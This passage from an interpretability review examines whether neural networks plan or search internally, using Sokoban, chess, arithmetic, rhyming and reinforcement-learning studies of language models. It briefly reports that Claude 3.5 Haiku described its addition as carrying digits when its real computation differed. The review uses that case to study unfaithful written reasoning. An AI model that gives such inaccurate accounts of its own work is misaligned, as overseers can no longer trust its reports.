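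It remains unclear whether the network compares whole plans. In one experiment, the researchers loaded two partly built routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter. It therefore doesn't compare the routes' total lengths. It normally finds short routes because they connect first.

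A search doesn't have to compare complete routes. A breadth-first flood in a maze keeps the first route to reach the exit. By the same standard, the Sokoban network searches for a route for a box even though it doesn't compare complete routes, because it develops several candidates, drops those that fail, and keeps one by a consistent criterion. It also chooses between routes that are both open, so it does more than fill in dead ends.

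The evidence for search is weaker for the puzzle as a whole than for individual routes. The hard part of Sokoban is often deciding which box goes to which target, and in what order, so that no box blocks another. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network reassigns boxes to different targets, but nobody has found the mechanism that evaluates these assignments. The network could choose them using learned rules of thumb and use search to find the routes.

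Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels act as a value function, because targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the network picks the route with the stronger activation. But those values don't include the penalty for each step, which affects the choice only through the order in which routes connect. It is unclear whether a preference built into the timing of a procedure counts as an explicit objective, and there is a similar dispute over attention layers that perform a gradient step. The case for an explicit objective is stronger for the Sokoban network, since its targets appear in its activations and moving a target on the board changes what it plans for.

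Leela's network represents future moves and uses them, but nobody has shown that it searches in the narrow sense of generating alternative lines of play and choosing among them by their outcomes.

### Why these cases give no rate

Researchers looked for planning in places where they were likely to find it. They studied the Sokoban network because it already behaved like a planner and its square-by-square layout makes plans unusually easy to read. They chose Leela because it is exceptionally strong, and kept only the 2.5% of puzzles most likely to need look-ahead. Because of this selection, the studies can show that planning exists, but not how common it is.

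Additional training runs add only a little evidence. All five of the Sokoban networks that Taufeeque and colleagues examined had path channels, but if only 55% of such runs produced them, all five would still have them about one time in 20. The five networks also shared a design and a task, so they provide almost no evidence about other architectures or games. Negative cases are harder to interpret and may attract less attention. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports one, in which a language model trained to play a small board game seems to rely on features of the prompt rather than an internal search.

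Estimating how often game-playing networks learn to plan would require choosing a set of networks before knowing how they behave, then applying the same test to all of them. The method Taufeeque and colleagues used to label channels automatically in their four extra networks makes this feasible for Sokoban. Researchers could train hundreds of networks with different numbers of levels, layers and repetitions, and count how many develop routes that grow, compete and get pruned. Chess has no comparable test yet because nobody knows the complete procedure Leela's network uses.

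## Heuristics and search in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, using one forward pass through a fixed stack of layers for each. It could search within a single pass, as the chess network may do, and researchers have to look for this kind of search in the model's activations. It could also search across many passes by writing down a candidate, checking it and trying another. This leaves a record in the text, although the record may not be accurate.

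### Arithmetic by overlapping heuristics

Arithmetic is a useful test of what a model does within one pass, because a short general method exists but the model could also store many of the answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four open models add, subtract, multiply and divide two numbers. Its main example was "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

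They first replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different calculation and recorded how much the answer changed. They then kept only the components with the largest effects and set every other component to its average activation. The remaining circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer relative to the highest score.

For each operation, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer were enough. A typical neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of certain answers. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. The table combines that neuron with two invented ones to show how the method could work for 226 − 68.

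| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 165 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **158** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Many answers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all three.

The 96% figure applies to the circuit, not to this explanation of how it works. The evidence for the explanation comes from switching neurons off. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the calculations that matched it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other calculations fell by less. Switching off the neurons that matched a particular calculation reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons. The researchers defined the types by looking at activation patterns, but the definitions fitted 91% of the important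 neurons.

The method isn't perfectly reliable. Calculations that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. The heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign of a different method at any stage. In the grokking experiments, a small network that learned only modular addition replaced its stored answers with one compact procedure. But a language model has much else to learn, and each arithmetic heuristic helps a little as soon as it forms. Nikankin and colleagues also note that a model with a separate token for each digit might learn something different.

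*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar mixture in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a stored fact about 6 and 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. The heuristic for 6 and 9 is also active in very different contexts, including astronomical tables and journal citations. In citations, it helps to predict a year from a volume number.

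When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation did not match the method the researchers had found, which is a reason to be cautious about treating written reasoning as a description of a model's computation.

As with modular addition, the models pick the highest-scoring answer without generating candidates and checking them against the problem, so this is not search in the narrow sense.

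### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The same study found something closer to planning in poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model chose the rhyme only when it reached the last word, they trained a second network to approximate parts of it with 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognisable concept.

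Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. They then suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" at each position in turn, which affected the final word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

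So the model represents a possible ending in advance and writes towards it. It also has two candidates active at once, which resembles the competition between routes in the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues traced that competition to particular weights, but nobody has shown how Haiku settles on one word, or whether it compares the lines that each would lead to. The evidence that Haiku plans therefore doesn't establish that it searches for the best plan.

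Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their features may have missed some of the plans.

### How common planning ahead is

Later studies tested open models, and their results depend heavily on how they define planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a".

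Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a". Features for the planned word helped cause the correct choice, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' errors. A model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning. But the researchers found the same mechanism in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is less plausible.

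Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, up to about 40% of second lines ended with the new rhyme. Without this intervention, larger models rhymed about 60% of the time. However, the words before the rhyme did not make the new ending easier to reach. The models seemed to begin the second line with little preparation, then retrieve the required sound near the end.

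Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have contained clues to it. One line began "Soaring above" and ended "where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered the model towards a different rhyme, the line ended "bathed in golden light" instead.

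The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while testing whether the new wording helped, and the steering may have been strong enough to hide a small benefit. Maar and colleagues traced the effect in one model mainly to two attention heads, which usually influence words near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found that larger models sometimes prepare a short phrase such as "in the night". Both studies are therefore compatible with planning over a few words, while planning the whole line seems less common.

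*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. In three model families, probes predicted the coming rhyme from activations at the line break more accurately in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B often adopted the new rhyme. In the other models, the information that determined the rhyme stayed at the last word of the first line. Reading the required sound from that word doesn't mean that a model has already chosen a word to match it.

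In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found that intervening at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme in four small models. Adding a feature there usually put the chosen word at the start of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing all the activations at that position also hardly affected the rhyme, so the choice of features alone cannot explain the negative result. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not a refutation of it.

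| Study | Models | Effect of changing activations at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The chosen word ended the line in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion parameters | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines in Gemma 3 27B; almost none in the others |
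| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6–2.6 billion parameters | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

Size alone cannot explain this pattern, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than the Gemma models but does not use the line break this way.

Planning can also vary from one token to the next. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet without planning but sometimes planned when it wrote code. In a task that required sorting pairs by their second element, the model wrote a comma after the list's name because features for the index "1", which came several tokens later, were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

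These abilities seem to be separate. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and the attention heads that carry rhymes in Maar and colleagues' study contribute little to answering questions. Wentworth predicted that training would favour a single search procedure that accepts any goal, and these results are evidence against that, at least within one forward pass of models this size.

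Ordinary training may also give a model little reason to plan. If the model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant". Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same weakness with path-star graphs. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model trained on its own output would face more pressure to plan, because it would have to continue from its own mistakes.

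### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains a model in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The training rewarded R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for marking off its reasoning in the required format, but did not specify how it should reason.

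For each problem, the current model writes 16 answers. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the training procedure compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer gets a value of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The procedure doesn't identify which steps helped, so a useful check and an irrelevant remark in the same correct answer get the same credit. Over many problems, the steps that help should appear more often in correct answers.

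This can reward search even when the model makes only one extra attempt. For example, a model might guess the right answer to a puzzle 10% of the time and be able to check guesses reliably. If it makes a second, independent guess whenever the first one fails, its success rate rises to 19%. With up to ten guesses, it reaches 65%. Training can therefore lengthen a search gradually, as in the experiments that started with easy problems. If the model can't tell right guesses from wrong ones, extra guesses help much less.

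During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. In one example it squared an equation twice, wrote "Wait", and reworked the steps from the start.

These conditions match several of the 2019 predictions. Writing text lets the model store intermediate results and adds serial steps. A 60-layer model that writes 2,000 tokens can perform up to 120,000 layers of computation in sequence, compared with 60 for an immediate answer. The training set was also varied. It contained about 208,000 problems, calculated from 32 problems per step, 10,400 steps and 1.6 passes through the set.

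DeepSeek also raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after 8,200 training steps, and attributes a jump in answer length and performance at that point to the change. The jump suggests that the earlier limit had been restricting useful computation, although it does not show how much of the additional text was search.

### Habits that training can build on

Room to write is not enough for a language model to learn to search effectively. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4, the player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B scored about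 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its work, backtracked from failed attempts, set subgoals and reasoned backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on examples of these behaviours. After reinforcement learning, Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen, even when every example had ended in a wrong answer. Examples padded to the same length with placeholder tokens did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical text selected for these behaviours also let Llama match Qwen.

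These experiments give strong evidence that a model's starting habits matter, because the researchers varied those habits and kept the later training the same. Reinforcement learning then selected among the habits. When the examples contained all four, Llama backtracked and checked its work more as training went on, but set fewer subgoals and reasoned backward less.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents advanced strategies as something a model develops by itself given the right incentives. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. The reward formula supports their point, because if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, they get the same correctness reward and it favours none of them. At a success rate of 5%, a group has a 56% chance of containing at least one right answer, but at 0.1% the chance is only 1.6%.

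But amplification can produce combinations that the original model would almost never write. Suppose a model checks its work in 1% of answers and, independently, tries a second method in 1%. It does both in one answer out of 10,000. If training raises each habit to 50%, it does both in a quarter of its answers. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends on how rare a behaviour must be to count as absent.

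R1-Zero's average scores don't settle the question either. An initial score of 15.6% could mean that the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem. In that case, it would solve a given problem at least once in 16 independent attempts 93% of the time, and training mostly made it more reliable. Or the model may have solved 15.6% of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case training let it solve new ones. A fair comparison would give the original model many attempts at each problem and count the problems that only the trained model ever solves, although a rare success could still be a lucky guess.

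### Written search and the original definition

A model that writes out several Countdown expressions, calculates each result and compares it with the target is searching in the narrow sense, with both the candidates and the criterion in the text. Hubinger and colleagues require a learned optimizer's search to be internal, so whether the model meets their definition depends partly on whether the text counts as part of the system.

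There is a good case for counting a language model's written reasoning as search, because the model reads that reasoning back and makes its attempts before giving a final answer. As with the right-hand rule in a maze, the test is whether the false starts happen before commitment.

On this view, no single pass needs to contain a search. One pass might use heuristics to propose the next expression, and another might use arithmetic heuristics to check it. The search comes from running these passes in sequence. AlphaGo similarly combines learned guesses with an explicit tree search, but people wrote its search procedure, whereas the language model learned to propose, check and try again through training.

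In Countdown, the objective is explicit but comes from the prompt, so the model can search for an expression equal to 32 in one conversation and 75 in the next. This fits Wentworth's idea of a procedure that accepts many goals, but it does not show that the model has a lasting goal of its own.

The written search must also affect the answer. A model could write a convincing search but get its final answer from a heuristic, just as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did not match how it added. Researchers could test this directly by changing the result of one written check and seeing whether the model abandons a candidate it would otherwise have kept. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence than a large increase in its use of the word "wait".

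### Training search back into direct answers

Further training can move some of the work from the text back into the forward pass. Early in its training on Countdown, Qwen wrote out its checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed one attempt after another until it reached the right answer, without commenting on the failures. The model might have learned to recognise wrong results within a forward pass, though the researchers did not examine its activations.

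Gandhi and colleagues also primed models with examples whose reasoning was left blank. After reinforcement learning, the models scored only about 30–35%, and Qwen stopped exploring the habits that had helped it. Training on examples without reasoning can therefore remove the written search without replacing it with an equally good direct method.

Another approach is to collect the final answers a model reaches after reasoning at length, then train a model to give those answers immediately. This would teach it the results of a search without specifying how to compute them. Leela's network, trained in a similar way, developed both look-ahead and heuristics. We might expect the same mixture in a language model, with the balance depending on how varied the problems are and how many serial steps they need.

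In Countdown, four numbers allow at most 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions that use each number once, counting the possible orders, operations and bracketings. A network might evaluate a useful share of these in parallel. Six numbers allow about 31 million, so a direct answer would depend much more on heuristics that rule out most of them. Similarly, the language model that output maze paths directly fell behind written search as the mazes grew.

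Training a model on another model's reasoning can preserve the search. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's reasoning, and those models learned to write long chains of reasoning themselves instead of compressing the procedure into one forward pass.

### The limits of evidence from large models

Large models can show that a behaviour is possible. The experiments on Haiku show that a network trained mainly to predict text can choose a word in advance, and R1-Zero's outputs show that a reward for correct answers can make written trial and error common. Identifying which condition produced the behaviour is much harder, because developers change the data, size and training method together and often don't publish the data. Search that seems to come from reinforcement learning might have begun as imitation of worked solutions in the pretraining text.

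The available tools also make some mechanisms easier to find than others. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can miss a step that works by changing where the model attends. Sandmann and colleagues also showed, for chess, that finding a mechanism does not establish that it determines the output.

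Most of the detailed results come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so a lack of long-range planning in them is only weak evidence about the strongest current systems. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow and develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace.

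Open models allow better tests of the causes. Researchers could train copies of the same pretrained model, varying one at a time the number of different problems, the maximum reasoning length and the reward. They could then count how often each model proposes and rejects candidates, and edit its written checks to see whether the final answer depends on them.
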